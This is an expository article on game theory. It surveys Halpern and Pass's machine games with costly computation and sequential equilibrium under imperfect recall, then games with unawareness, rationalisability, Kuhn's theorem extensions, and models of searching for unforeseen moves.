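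Modeling players as Turing machines whose complexity lowers their payoffs offers a way to fill both gaps. A driver whose machine is in the same state at both exits is absent-minded. A machine with one more state could tell the exits apart and get him home, raising his expected payoff from 4/3 to 4. He would choose to be absent-minded only if the extra state lowered his payoff by more than 8/3. In the problem with the move by chance, remembering that move would raise a player's expected payoff by 0.5, from 3 to (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5.

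### Changing machines in the middle of a run

To define equilibrium in the new tree, Halpern and Pass must define what it means for a player to change her mind at a state. They write (*M*, *q*, *M*′) for the machine that runs like *M* until it reaches state *q* and like *M*′ from then on.

This combined machine does not always exist. *M* may pass through some state on its way to *q* that *M*′ also uses after *q*, but with different instructions. The combined machine has only one set of instructions for each state, so it would either start behaving like *M*′ too early or fail to do so later. Halpern and Pass therefore consider a switch only if the two machines agree on every state that *M* uses before *q* and *M*′ uses after it. The game must also allow the combined machine.

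The player also needs beliefs. At each state, these give the probability that the run passes through each history in the information set, given that it reaches the state. The probabilities can add up to more than 1, because one run may pass through the same state twice, as the driver may come to two exits. Halpern and Pass require the probabilities to sum to 1 only over the histories in which the machine first enters the state, and they calculate expected payoffs from those histories. For states the run never reaches, they take limits of beliefs under small random errors, as in standard sequential equilibrium.

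They then define two kinds of equilibrium, which differ in the switches a player may consider. A combined machine is a *local variant* of *M* if it has the same complexity as *M* on every run that does not reach *q*. The condition for both kinds of equilibrium is

*U*ᵢ(*M*ᵢ, *M*₋ᵢ | *q*) ≥ *U*ᵢ((*M*ᵢ, *q*, *M*′ᵢ), *M*₋ᵢ | *q*),

where *M*₋ᵢ stands for the other players' machines and *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff once her machine has reached *q*. In an *ex ante sequential equilibrium*, this must hold for every switch that produces a local variant. In an *interim sequential equilibrium*, it must hold for every switch that the game allows.

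The ex ante version describes a player who commits to a machine before play but wants it to be a good choice wherever the run leads. The interim version describes a player who can reconsider at each state and no longer cares how much computation her machine would have needed on other inputs. The interim test covers more switches, so every interim equilibrium is also an ex ante one. Every ex ante equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a switch at the starting state replaces the whole machine.

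### An example with two machines

Halpern and Pass recast the problem with the chance move as a one-player machine game. The player's input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and she chooses between two machines, *M*₀ and *M*₁. Both read the input in state *q*₀ and enter *q*₁ after a 0 or *q*₂ after a 1. From *q*₂, both use state *q*₄ to write 11, then halt. From *q*₁, *M*₀ halts without writing anything, while *M*₁ uses an extra state, *q*₃, to write 00.

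The player gets 2 for an empty output on either input, 3 for writing 00 if the input is 0, and 4 for writing 11 if the input is 1. Using *M*₀ subtracts nothing from this payoff, and using *M*₁ subtracts 0.75 whatever the input.

| Input | Payoff from *M*₀ | Payoff from *M*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 − 0.75 = 3.25 |
| Average | 3 | 2.75 |

*M*₀ has the higher average, so it is a Nash equilibrium of this one-player game. The extra state improves the result by 1 on half of the inputs, which raises the average by 0.5, but using it subtracts 0.75 from the player's payoff on every input.

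Now suppose the machine has read a 0 and is in *q*₁. *M*₀ will earn 2, but switching to *M*₁ earns 2.25, because the player gains the full 1 and computation still subtracts only 0.75. *M*₀ is therefore not an interim sequential equilibrium. It is an ex ante one, because the machine that results from the switch is *M*₁, whose computation also subtracts 0.75 more on input 1. The run on input 1 never reaches *q*₁, so *M*₁ is not a local variant of *M*₀ and the ex ante test does not consider it. *M*₁ isn't an interim equilibrium either, because the player would rather switch to *M*₀ at the start. The game has no interim equilibrium.

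In Piccione and Rubinstein's version, the corresponding change of plan was not a legitimate strategy, because it required the player to act differently at two points in the tree that she couldn't tell apart. The machine game allows the change because the player acquires a state that distinguishes the two points, though having that state lowers her payoff.

### When the two kinds of equilibrium agree

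The example depends on subtracting 0.75 from the player's payoff for including *q*₃ in the machine, even on runs that don't use it. If the 0.75 were subtracted only on runs that pass through *q*₃, *M*₁ would yield 2.25 on input 0 and 4 on input 1, an average of 3.125. The player would then prefer *M*₁ at the start as well as at *q*₁.

Halpern and Pass call a complexity function *local* if a switch at a state *q* never changes the complexity of runs that don't reach *q*. Every switch then produces a local variant, so the ex ante and interim tests cover the same switches and the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. Running time and memory used are local, because what a machine would do after *q* doesn't affect a run that never reaches *q*.

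The total number of states is local only if switching machines leaves it unchanged. Halpern and Pass find that restriction reasonable if we think of the states as a player's hardware and the table of instructions as her software, since she can't acquire new hardware during a calculation. Under this restriction, she could not switch from *M*₀ to *M*₁ at *q*₁, because *M*₁ has one more state.

Another example shows why a player might want a bigger machine only after she has started. Let *x* be a string of *n* binary digits that has no shorter description. The player receives a random position in *x* and wins 10 if her machine outputs the digit at that position and is not too large. A wrong answer or an oversized machine gives her a large negative payoff. She can also use a simple machine that reads the first digit of the position and stops without answering, for a payoff of 0. No permitted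 machine can store all of *x*, so using the simple machine is the only Nash equilibrium. But once that machine has read a 0, the player knows that the position is in the first half of *x*. A machine that stores only that half is small enough, and she would switch to it and win, so this game has no interim equilibrium either.

Halpern and Pass set the size limit at 0.9*n* states and argue that a smaller machine containing all of *x* would be a shorter description of *x*. This step is doubtful because each entry in a machine's table specifies one of many possible next states, so it can store several digits. The argument works if the limit applies instead to the length of the machine's description.

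The agreement between the two kinds of equilibrium also depends on when a player reconsiders. The definitions assume that she does so the first time her machine enters a state. Halpern made a similar assumption in 1997, which Piccione and Rubinstein found hard to make sense of. They saw no reason for a driver who is happy with his plan to rule out being at the second exit, although a driver who wants to change his plan might infer that he is at the first, since he would otherwise have changed it earlier.

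Halpern and Pass defend the assumption for players whose decision to reconsider depends only on the information set they are in, because such a player reconsiders on first arrival if she ever does. The assumption fails in another case they describe, where a person has a small probability at each step of looking in on the machine, seeing its state and deciding whether to replace it. If beliefs reflect this possibility, a machine version of the driver's problem can have a Nash equilibrium but no interim equilibrium, even with a local complexity function, so the driver's difficulty returns.

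In the companion paper on imperfect recall, Halpern and Pass write such interruptions into the tree of the original driver's problem. At each exit, with a small probability ε, nature gives the driver a chance to reconsider. He gets at most one chance and remembers having had it. The exits after an interruption form a separate information set, so a single plan can specify different behaviour there. As ε shrinks to zero, the best plan made in the bar approaches leaving with probability 1/3 if he has not been interrupted and 2/3 if he has. Both of the numbers that had seemed to conflict are therefore part of one consistent plan. This supports Piccione and Rubinstein's view that the original model left out details that matter, although it settles the answer only for a driver who is interrupted in this way.

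### Unused states and the existence of equilibrium

Sequential equilibrium normally excludes Nash equilibria that depend on bad plans for situations that never arise. A machine can contain such a plan too. Suppose a player earns 1 for outputting her input and 0 otherwise, the input is always 0, and computation is free. One machine reads the input, enters one state after a 0 and another after a 1, and outputs 0 in both. It earns 1, so it is a Nash equilibrium. But in the state that follows a 1, the player would do better to output 1, so the machine is not an ex ante sequential equilibrium.

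Halpern and Pass prove that every Nash equilibrium is an ex ante sequential equilibrium when removing a state that a run doesn't reach always lowers the machine's complexity, and lower complexity always raises the player's payoff. In such a game, a player gains by deleting any state that play has no chance of reaching, so in a Nash equilibrium play must reach every state of every machine with positive probability. Suppose a player could gain by switching to a local variant at one of these states. The switch would raise her payoff on runs that reach the state and leave it unchanged on all others, so she would also gain on average from the start, which contradicts Nash equilibrium.

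The theorem removes plans for situations that players never face from their machines, rather than making those plans sensible. A player therefore can't hold a threat in reserve if carrying it out would need a state of its own, which is why tit for tat fails in Rubinstein's model.

The theorem also doesn't extend to interim equilibrium. Play reaches every state of *M*₀, but the player still wants to switch at *q*₁. If switches can add states, a complexity function that penalizes unused states can't be local, because adding a state raises the complexity of runs that never use it. A game can satisfy both conditions only if players can't add states during a run, as in the comparison with hardware.

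Halpern and Pass can't guarantee that a sequential equilibrium exists in general, because some machine games have no Nash equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors when randomising lowers a player's utility. But if the players choose from a finite set of machines and the game has a Nash equilibrium, it also has an ex ante sequential equilibrium with the same probability of each outcome. The proof starts from the Nash equilibrium and modifies it at a state where some player could gain from a local change to her instructions. Play never reaches such a state, because otherwise she would have gained from making the change at the start. Replacing her instructions there with the best local variant therefore leaves the outcome unchanged. Repeating this step finitely many times fixes all the remaining states.

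For infinite sets of machines, they prove existence under different conditions. The game must have a Nash equilibrium, adding unused states must never help a player, and no player's payoff may depend on the complexity of anyone else's machine, which rules out races between machines. Each player can then delete the states that play doesn't reach without affecting the other players.

### Games in which players move more than once

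So far each player has computed a single action and observed nothing while computing, so the tree amounts to a collection of separate one-person problems. Halpern and Pass extend the tree to underlying games with several moves by using interactive Turing machines, which can send and receive messages. All messages go through a mediator, another machine that serves as the go-between for the players' moves. The mediator follows fixed rules and has no payoff, and the amount of computation it does doesn't affect any player's payoff.

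The underlying game must have perfect recall, so its information sets represent only the information a player never received, not what she has forgotten. A bridge player, for example, can't see her opponents' cards however good her memory is, but she may also have forgotten some of the bidding. The information sets limit which histories she can tell apart, and her choice of machine determines how many of those distinctions she keeps. A machine can end in the same state after two histories that the underlying game separates, but it can't separate histories in which the player has received the same information.

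#### Alice and Bob

Halpern and Pass illustrate the extension with a game between Alice and Bob. Alice plays *c* or *d*. If she plays *d*, the game ends and each gets 1. If she plays *c*, Bob chooses between *c*, which gives each of them 3, and *d*, which gives each of them 0.

The tree has the same shape as the small example with A and B. Alice playing *d* while Bob plans to play *d* is again a Nash equilibrium, but Bob's plan again prevents it from being an ordinary sequential equilibrium. In the only sequential equilibrium, both play *c*.

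In the machine version, the mediator tells Bob what Alice has played, and Bob's machine outputs a string of 0s and 1s. The string 0 stands for *c*, and every other string, including the empty one, stands for *d*. Suppose first that computation does not reduce the players' payoffs. Let *D* be a machine that outputs 1 without reading anything. If both players use *D*, they both play *d*, and this is now both an ex ante and an interim sequential equilibrium. Bob's machine never reads the mediator's message, so it has no state in which he knows that Alice has played *c*, and the test that excluded his bad plan in the ordinary game does not apply.

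Bob could switch at the start to a machine that reads the message, but he has no reason to, since he expects Alice to play *d* and gets 1 whatever he does. Alice has no reason to play *c*, since she knows that Bob's machine will output *d* regardless. Not reading the message works like a commitment for Bob, even though he gains nothing from it and both players get 1 instead of 3.

If using more states lowers a player's payoff, both playing *d* is still an ex ante and interim sequential equilibrium, but with a different machine. Instead of *D*, which has two states, both players use a machine with one state that halts at once. Its output is the empty string, which also stands for *d*. Both playing *c* is also an equilibrium, as long as the reduction in payoff is moderate.

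That outcome depends on the code. Suppose the empty string stood for *c* instead, with the same charge for states. The machine that halts at once would then be Bob's best choice whatever Alice did, because *c* never earns him less than *d* and every other machine has a larger charge. Alice would do best to use the same machine, and each would get 3 before the charge. The equilibrium in which both play *d* would disappear, although the moves and payoffs of the underlying game would be unchanged.

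An analyst who turns a game tree into a machine game therefore has to justify the code as well as the complexity function. The output with the lowest complexity acts as a default move, so it should correspond to what the player would do without thinking. Halpern and Pass leave open which translation is right, and suggest only that a simple mediator may be more reasonable than a complicated one.

They also suggest modelling a weaker player as choosing from a smaller set of machines. She still knows every machine in her set and how much running each one would reduce her payoff. During play she may learn which of them she should have chosen, but she cannot compute her way to discovering a machine or a move that was missing from the tree at the start.

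## Describing a game in which players have not considered every move

A machine game has one tree, and every player knows it. A player who has never thought of a move can't reason about a tree that contains it, and the other players may have to guess which smaller tree she has in mind. An analyst describing such a game needs several trees and has to say which one each player believes is the true game at each point. Halpern and Rêgo worked out a general way to do this.

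### Awareness levels and perceived games

The description starts with an ordinary extensive-form game, called the underlying game, which contains every move that anyone can make. An augmented game is a tree of moves from the underlying game that also specifies a player's awareness level wherever she has to move. Her awareness level is the set of histories of the underlying game that she has in mind at that point. An augmented game can leave out some of the underlying game's moves and players. It can also contain extra moves by nature, which represent a player's uncertainty about what someone else is aware of.

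The modeller's game is the augmented game that an all-knowing observer would write down. It includes every player and every move, with the true probabilities for nature's moves. It also shows how awareness changes during play, which the analyst has to specify because the underlying game does not determine it. In the small example with A and B, the analyst might specify that B thinks of his down move when he sees A play across. Similarly, an investor who uses an unfamiliar strategy in a financial market may reveal it to her rivals and has to take that into account.

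Each of the other augmented games is one that some player could take to be the true game. A function *F* connects them:

*F*(*G*, *h*) = (*G*′, *I*).

If *F* assigns the pair (*G*′, *I*) to history *h* of game *G*, the player who moves at *h* believes that she is playing *G*′, her perceived game, and that play has reached information set *I* of *G*′. Applying *F* to the histories of *G*′ where other players move gives the games that she thinks they perceive.

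Now suppose that A and B both know every move in the small example, but A is not sure about B. She gives probability *p* to his being unaware of his down move. B knows that she is unsure, and he knows *p*. Describing this situation takes three augmented games:

| Game | Contents | Who takes it to be the true game |
|---|---|---|
| Modeller's game | The full tree, with both players aware of every move | B, if he is aware of down |
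| A's game | Nature makes B unaware of down with probability *p*, then the players play the full tree | A |
| Reduced game | The tree without B's down move | B, if he is unaware of down, and A as that B imagines her |

At the start of the modeller's game, *F* gives A's game, where A's information set contains one point for each of nature's two moves. If nature makes B unaware in A's game and A plays across, *F* gives the reduced game, because the unaware B believes that across is his only move. If nature instead makes B aware, *F* gives the modeller's game. A is uncertain whether B is aware, but she perceives only one game because it includes her uncertainty as a move by nature.

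### Keeping the perceived games consistent

Halpern and Rêgo place 25 conditions on the augmented games and *F*, several of which relate the game a player perceives to what she is aware of. Apart from nature's extra moves, her perceived game contains exactly the histories she is aware of. Nobody in it is aware of anything that she is not, so A can imagine that B has overlooked a move, but not that B knows of a move A has overlooked. The player also expects to keep perceiving the same game, so in the basic model she never considers that she might discover something.

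A player's awareness level must also be the same at every point of an information set, because it depends only on her information. Her perceived game can change only if she becomes aware of more. If she has a history in mind at one of her moves, she must still have it in mind at all her later moves.

That last condition extends perfect recall, so it excludes the forgetful players of the previous section. Halpern and Rêgo admit that perfect recall is unrealistic in a long chess game, where typical players don't remember every move, and they expect that combining forgetting with unawareness will raise new difficulties.

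The basic model also assumes that players agree about payoffs, who moves when and what each player observes in the parts of the game they are aware of. Halpern and Rêgo show how to drop these assumptions. In the most general version, a player's perceived game may have very little to do with the real one.

Unawareness also changes the meaning of an information set. In standard theory, an information set contains the histories that the player considers possible. Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each moves twice before seeing the other's moves, and defection has never occurred to Bob. After Alice's first move, his information set in the modeller's game still contains the history in which she defected, although he can't consider that history possible. Halpern and Rêgo therefore define an information set as the histories in which a player has received the same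 signals.

### A separate strategy for each perceived game

A player who has overlooked a move can't make a complete plan for the game, so Halpern and Rêgo give her a collection of local strategies, one for each game she believes at some point that she is playing. Her local strategy for *G* determines what she does whenever she believes she is playing *G*. It must prescribe the same behaviour at any two points where *F* gives the same game and information set, because she believes she is in the same position at both.

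Her local strategies for different games don't have to resemble each other, since discovering one move may lead her to change everything else. Halpern and Rêgo considered requiring some consistency but found no requirement that they thought should hold in every game. By their account, a similar model by Jing Li requires a player to act the same way at an information set of the underlying game whenever she has the same moves in mind there, whichever game she perceives. Taken literally, this would make A choose the same first move in A's game and in the reduced game, since she can play down or across in both. But B's down move gives her a good reason to choose differently.

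A generalised Nash equilibrium is a collection σ of local strategies, one for each player and perceived game, such that

*U*ᵢ(σ | *G*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(σ′ | *G*)

for every player *i*, every game *G* that *i* perceives at some point, and every σ′ that differs from σ only in *i*'s local strategy for *G*. Here *U*ᵢ(σ | *G*) is *i*'s expected payoff if *G* is the true game. The definition treats a player who perceives one game and the same player when she perceives another as two separate agents. Halpern and Rêgo justify this by pointing out that a player who discovers a move can't go back and change what she has already done. Before the discovery, she had no way to prepare for it.

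In the reduced game of the running example, A plays down, as she did when she had overlooked B's down move herself. In the modeller's game, B plays down if he expects to move. Across then earns A 2(1 − *p*) on average in her own game, just as it did when *p* was the probability that chance had blocked B's move, and down earns her 1. She can therefore play across only if *p* is at most one half. The game has these equilibria in which nobody randomises:

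| Player and perceived game | First equilibrium, *p* ≤ ½ | Second equilibrium, *p* ≥ ½ | Third equilibrium, any *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in A's game | across | down | down |
| A in the reduced game | down | down | down |
| B in the modeller's game | down | down | across |
| B in the reduced game | across | across | across |

In the second equilibrium both players get 1, although both know every move and would prefer (2,3). A's doubt about what B has noticed is enough to prevent that outcome.

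The third equilibrium does not depend on *p*. A expects B to play across whether or not he is aware of down, so she plays down and he never moves. This equilibrium also holds if an aware B plans to play down with some probability *q*, as long as *q* is low enough. Across then earns A 2(1 − *p*)*q*, and she has no reason to switch from down if this is at most 1. With *p* = 0.2, *q* can be as high as 0.625. A low *p* therefore allows A to play across but doesn't guarantee that she will.

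### Gluing the perceived games together

Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has a generalised Nash equilibrium by turning it into a standard game. They first remove branches that nobody could take. A's game, for example, contains a down move for B even where nature has made him unaware of it, because A knows about the move. B can't choose a move he is unaware of, so they remove it there.

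They then join the trees with an opening move by nature, which selects one of the augmented games. Each game can have any positive probability of being selected. Every pair of a player and a perceived game becomes a separate player. The running example has four: A in A's game, A in the reduced game, B in the modeller's game and B in the reduced game. Each gets the usual payoff if nature selects the game that this player perceives, and 0 otherwise.

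Suppose nature selects each of the three games with probability 1/3. The player who represents A in A's game gets a non-zero payoff only if nature selects that game. If an aware B plays down, this player therefore expects 2(1 − *p*)/3 from playing across and 1/3 from playing down. Both payoffs are divided by three, so the threshold for *p* is still one half. The same reasoning applies to every player, so the Nash equilibria of the glued game correspond exactly to the generalised Nash equilibria of the original.

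The glued game is guaranteed to have an equilibrium because each player has finitely many strategies and a payoff that depends on only finitely many other players. These conditions matter because there may be infinitely many perceived games, and a standard game with infinitely many players can lack an equilibrium.

### Ruling out plans that a player would not carry out

The third equilibrium of the running example depends on a plan that B would regret carrying out. One defence of such plans is that the player chooses a program to play for him and then leaves, so he can't change his mind. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) argues that this defence fails when awareness can change. A player who discovers a move has to write a new program that accounts for it, and if he can do that, he can also drop a threat that would hurt him to carry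 out.

They therefore extend sequential equilibrium to games with awareness. Each local strategy must be optimal, given the player's beliefs, at every information set of the game she perceives, and her beliefs may cover only histories in that game. In the running example, a B who is aware of down must now plan to play it, which eliminates the third equilibrium. A plays across if *p* is below one half and down if it is above.

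A player can suffer because others wrongly think she is unaware of something. In another example from Rêgo and Halpern, both players know every move, but player 1 thinks player 2 has overlooked a move called L. He plays L because he expects her to choose *r*. She knows about L and chooses *l* instead, which gives him −10 and her −1. If she could have told him beforehand that she knew about L, he would have played a safer move and each would have received 1. But if *l* gave her 3 instead of −1, she would gain from his mistake and have no reason to correct it.

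#### Why existence needs a different proof

A sequential equilibrium of the glued game can make no sense in the original game, so the glued game does not prove that a generalised sequential equilibrium exists. Rêgo and Halpern show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which A moves first and can also end the game by escaping, which gives her 5. Both players know every move, but A thinks that B may be unaware of the escape move. A escapes whenever she knows that she can, so a B who knows about the escape move does not expect to get a turn.

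If he does have to move, sequential equilibrium requires him to have beliefs about how play reached him. In the glued game, his information set contains histories from the game he perceives, the modeller's game and A's game. The standard definition allows him to be certain that nature selected A's game. His payoff in that part of the tree is always 0, so cooperating is as good as defecting, and the glued game has a sequential equilibrium in which he cooperates. But in the game he perceives, defecting is better for him whatever A has done.

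Rêgo and Halpern fix this by specifying which histories in each information set the player considers possible and restricting the player's beliefs to those histories. They call an equilibrium under this restriction a conditional sequential equilibrium and prove that one always exists in glued games of this kind. When the right histories are specified, these equilibria correspond exactly to the generalised sequential equilibria of the original game with awareness, so every such game has at least one generalised sequential equilibrium.

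The definition still treats an unexpected move as a small mistake. This is harder to defend here than in a standard game, because the player who made the move may instead know something the observer has overlooked. Rêgo and Halpern acknowledge that other treatments of surprise might work better. They defend theirs by arguing that in their model the description of the game, not the equilibrium concept, determines how awareness changes.

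### A forest of trees

In *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012) describe these games more compactly and avoid equilibrium. They begin with a tree of physical moves and form smaller trees from parts of it. A player's information set at a point in one tree may lie in a smaller tree, in which case she is unaware of whatever the smaller tree leaves out. The location of the information set shows both what she knows and what she is aware of, so the model needs no separate awareness level. Heifetz and colleagues consider this simpler than Halpern and Rêgo's approach, which defines information sets in the underlying game and then needs extra conditions to connect them with those in the perceived games.

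Yossi Feinberg takes another, syntactic approach, which lists what each player is aware of, what she is aware that each other player is aware of, and so on without end. Heifetz and colleagues object that even a standard game then requires infinitely many copies of the same tree. Halpern and Rêgo object that in Feinberg's model for extensive-form games, a player's awareness level determines the game she perceives. Two players might have the same moves in mind and agree about what a third player is aware of, but disagree about which game the third player thinks she is playing. *F* can represent this because it can assign different games to the same awareness level.

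Halpern and Rêgo also disagree with Feinberg about chance moves. Suppose nature has three moves with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a player has overlooked the last one. Feinberg's rule rescales the other two, so she gives them probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Halpern and Rêgo accept this if the probabilities are objective, but not as a general rule. They point out that a player who becomes aware of a chance event may have no idea how likely it is.

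#### Reasoning about why a player moved

Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium suits players who make discoveries. An equilibrium can be seen as the end point of a learning process or as an agreement among the players, but a discovery changes a player's view of the game itself, and it is hard to see why players would already have a convention for the new game. Heifetz and colleagues instead adapt extensive-form rationalisability, which the economist David Pearce introduced in 1984.

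The procedure eliminates strategies in rounds. The first round removes every strategy that is not optimal under any beliefs about the other players. In each later round, a player must believe that the others are using strategies that have survived so far, as long as those strategies could have led to the point she is at. If none of them could have, she believes the others are using the strategies that survived the most rounds among those that could. The round then removes every strategy that is not optimal under any beliefs of this kind, and the procedure stops when no more strategies can be removed. Heifetz and colleagues prove that every player always has at least one strategy left.

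A strategy in this model gives an action for every information set in every tree, but no player has to have all of these actions in mind. The strategy records what a player would do in each state of mind that she might have, or that someone else might attribute to her.

The procedure lets players infer each other's intentions from past moves, which game theorists call forward induction. Heifetz and colleagues use it to show that being unaware of a move differs from being unable to make it. Two players each choose a concert, and player 1's payoff comes first:

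| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky | Player 2: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Player 2 always does best by going to the Mozart concert, if he can. Suppose first that the concert is out of town and he can get there only if player 1 lends him her car. If she lends it, both go to Mozart and she gets 2. If she doesn't, he can infer that she hopes for more than 2, which only the Bach concert can give her, so he goes to Bach too. She foresees this, keeps the car and gets 3.

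Now suppose the concert is in town, but player 2 has never heard of it and player 1 can tell him. If she says nothing, he doesn't know that she had anything to tell him, so he can't infer anything from her silence and might choose either Bach or Stravinsky. Player 1 may therefore tell him and settle for a payoff of 2, or say nothing, go to Bach and risk getting 0 if he goes to Stravinsky.

The procedure also distinguishes being unaware of a possibility from assigning it zero probability. In a second example, a decision maker chooses between policies 0 and 1. Each policy is right in one state of nature, and choosing the wrong one lowers her payoff and her adviser's by 1 each. The adviser sees the state and recommends a policy, and a false recommendation lowers his payoff by another 10. She is certain that policy 0 is right, but he recommends policy 1.

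If she has both states in mind but gave the second probability zero, she looks for an explanation of his advice. Only the second state makes the advice rational, so she switches to policy 1. If she is unaware of the second state, she concludes that he has behaved irrationally and stays with policy 0. An analyst who represented her unawareness as a zero probability would therefore predict the wrong choice. Heifetz and colleagues also describe a decision maker who responds to the surprise by imagining a nonexistent state in which the adviser's interests conflict with hers, so she ignores his advice.

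Rêgo and Halpern study games in which everyone moves once, at the same time, and is aware of every move, but the players may perceive different games. For any combination of rationalisable pure strategies, they show how to choose the perceived games so that the players actually play that combination in a generalised Nash equilibrium. In these games, generalised Nash equilibrium therefore adds little to rationalisability unless the analyst has independent evidence about what the players perceive.

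### Randomising when awareness can grow

A player can randomise by picking a complete plan at random before play, which is a mixed strategy, or by randomising separately at each information set, which is a behaviour strategy. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every point in the tree the same probability, whatever the other players do. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a standard game, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the player has perfect recall.

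*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2026) extends the first part of the theorem to the forest-of-trees model. The result is useful because a player can't pick a complete plan at random if it involves moves she hasn't thought of, but she can always randomise among the moves she has in mind. Foo and Schipper interpret both kinds of strategy mainly as other people's conjectures about what she will do.

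Perfect recall alone does not stop a player who has overlooked a move from inventing a false history. In one example, player 1 chooses left, middle or right, and player 2 is unaware of right. After middle, player 2 chooses *a* or *b*, and if he chooses *b*, he then chooses *a*′ or *b*′. After right, he goes directly to the choice between *a*′ and *b*′. His only explanation for being there is that player 1 chose middle and he himself chose *b*, which he never did.

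Suppose he tosses a coin before play to choose between two plans, "*a* and *a*′" and "*b* and *b*′". After middle, he then plays *a* half the time and *b* followed by *b*′ the other half. A behaviour strategy can match this only if it always chooses *b*′ over *a*′. But after right, the coin toss leads him to play *a*′ half the time, which that behaviour strategy never does. Foo and Schipper rule out such cases with a condition they call nondelusion, which allows a player to miss part of what is going on but requires her information set to contain a copy of the point that play has actually reached.

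Foo and Schipper also had to decide what it means for a strategy to lead to a point in the tree, because actual play may differ from what players expect. If A were unaware of B's down move and played across, she would expect B to play across too, giving payoffs of (0,2), but B would play down, giving (2,3). They prove the equivalence both for the play that players expect and for the play that occurs.

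The converse fails when players can become aware of moves during play. Suppose a player has four moves but is aware of only two. If she made either of the other two, she would become aware of both but would not know which one she had made. She lacks perfect recall, but the equivalence still holds because she can't choose a move she is unaware of, so she never reaches the point where she would forget. Foo and Schipper concede that people sometimes act in ways they haven't considered, as when a fighter pilot presses the wrong button without noticing. They recover the converse by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path of play, and they believe, based on an example, that no much weaker condition would work. Under this condition, players may still differ in what they are aware of, but nobody can discover a move during the game.

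## Deciding whether to keep looking for new moves

In the basic model of games with unawareness, a player who has overlooked a move believes that her perceived game is complete, so she has no reason to look for more moves. Real players often suspect that they have missed something. A chess player who dislikes every move she has considered may believe that a better one exists, and a general may believe that the enemy has a weapon he can't picture. This awareness of unawareness gives a player a reason to search, but she must then decide how long to continue.

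### A placeholder for an unknown move

Halpern and Rêgo represent such a suspicion by adding a virtual move to the perceived game. It stands for a move that the player believes someone can make but that she can't describe. She can add several at the same point, for herself as well as for other players. After each one, she writes down as much as she can about what would follow. If she has no idea, she ends the game there and estimates the payoffs, much as a chess program evaluates the position where its search stops.

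In the small example, suppose A has overlooked B's down move but suspects that B can do something other than play across. She adds a virtual move for B and estimates that it would give her *a* and him *b*. If *b* is above 2, she expects him to choose the virtual move, so she plays across if *a* is above 1. If she estimates *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2.5, she plays across, B plays down, and they get (2,3). If she estimates *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 4, she plays down and both get 1. Her perceived game has the same moves in both cases, so her choice differs only because she guessed different payoffs.

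Those guesses can be badly wrong. Halpern and Rêgo require a perceived game to match the underlying game only in the histories that contain no virtual moves. A player may believe in a move that doesn't exist, and she may be completely wrong about what would follow a real one. The modeller's game never contains virtual moves, because the modeller knows every real move. Halpern and Rêgo prove, again by gluing the games together, that every game of this kind has a generalised Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium takes the players' guesses as given.

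Halpern and Rêgo mention two ways in which a suspicion that unknown moves exist could change behaviour. A country that thinks its enemy has an unknown technology may make peace overtures, and a player may put off a decision because she might learn about more moves in the meantime. A virtual move of her own is only a placeholder, and she can't carry it out until she discovers what it stands for. To work out how long a delay is worthwhile, she needs to know how likely that discovery is and how long it would take, but they give no rule for either.

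### Players who see only a few moves ahead

Most models of unawareness assume that a player sees at least some of the ways the game could end. *Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) drops this assumption. Its sight function assigns to each point in the tree a finite set of continuations that the player moving there can see, and none of these has to reach the end of the game.

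The player compares the last positions within her sight using a list of properties ranked by priority. In Grossi and Turrini's chess example, Black ranks checkmating White above a draw, and a draw above having more material. Position A is at least as good as position B if, for every listed property that B has and A lacks, A has a more important one that B lacks.

Black has a king and a pawn that is two squares from becoming a queen, and White has a king and two pawns. Black is short of time and looks only two moves ahead. He sees that advancing the pawn gets him a queen and that neither of his king moves gains material, so he advances it. White brings his king closer, so Black's only legal move is to turn the pawn into a queen. White then checkmates him with a pawn.

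The checkmate is the fourth move in this line, counting both players' moves, so Black has to look four moves ahead to see that he loses. If he looked three moves ahead instead of two, he would see himself with a new queen and be even more confident. A player who stops searching when one more step wouldn't change her mind can therefore miss a loss that two more steps would reveal.

Grossi and Turrini adapt backward induction to players with short sight, prove that an equilibrium exists, and show that these games are a special class of Halpern and Rêgo's games with awareness. They leave open what determines how far a player sees. Black can't choose to look further in their model, so he can't use it to decide whether looking further would be worth the time.

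### When another attempt pays

The basic rule for a single attempt is to search if

*p* × *g* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a discovery, *g* is the expected gain from making one and *c* is the cost of the attempt.

Halpern and Pass apply the same reasoning to thinking in general in their decision theory with costly computation. The value of a computation is how much it raises the player's expected payoff, minus its cost to her. In their example, a player guessing a hidden bit stops after five noisy signals because two more would add less to her expected payoff than they cost.

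This player can do this calculation because she knows how reliable the signals are and what a correct guess is worth. Someone looking for a move she can't describe doesn't know how likely she is to find it, and she can't work out what it would be worth without knowing what it does.

### Putting a value on the unforeseeable

In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) let the player guess both numbers. They study an agent who acts on her beliefs about what causes what and changes those beliefs when she sees something they can't explain. In their main model, she always acts as if the truth were among the possibilities she has in mind, even after being wrong about this several times.

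They then describe an "introspective" agent, who allows for being wrong again. For each action *a*, she has a probability ξ(*a*) that it will lead to a surprise. She also has a number *v*\*, her best guess at the value of learning something that she can't foresee. Her value for the action is

ξ(*a*)*v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*))*K*(*a*),

where *K*(*a*) is what she expects to get, now and later, if nothing surprising happens this time.

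One of their examples of agents without this kind of introspection is a tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The tribe gets 9 from a day with the ritual and expects 0 from a day without it. Its members never skip the ritual, so they never find out that the sun would rise without it.

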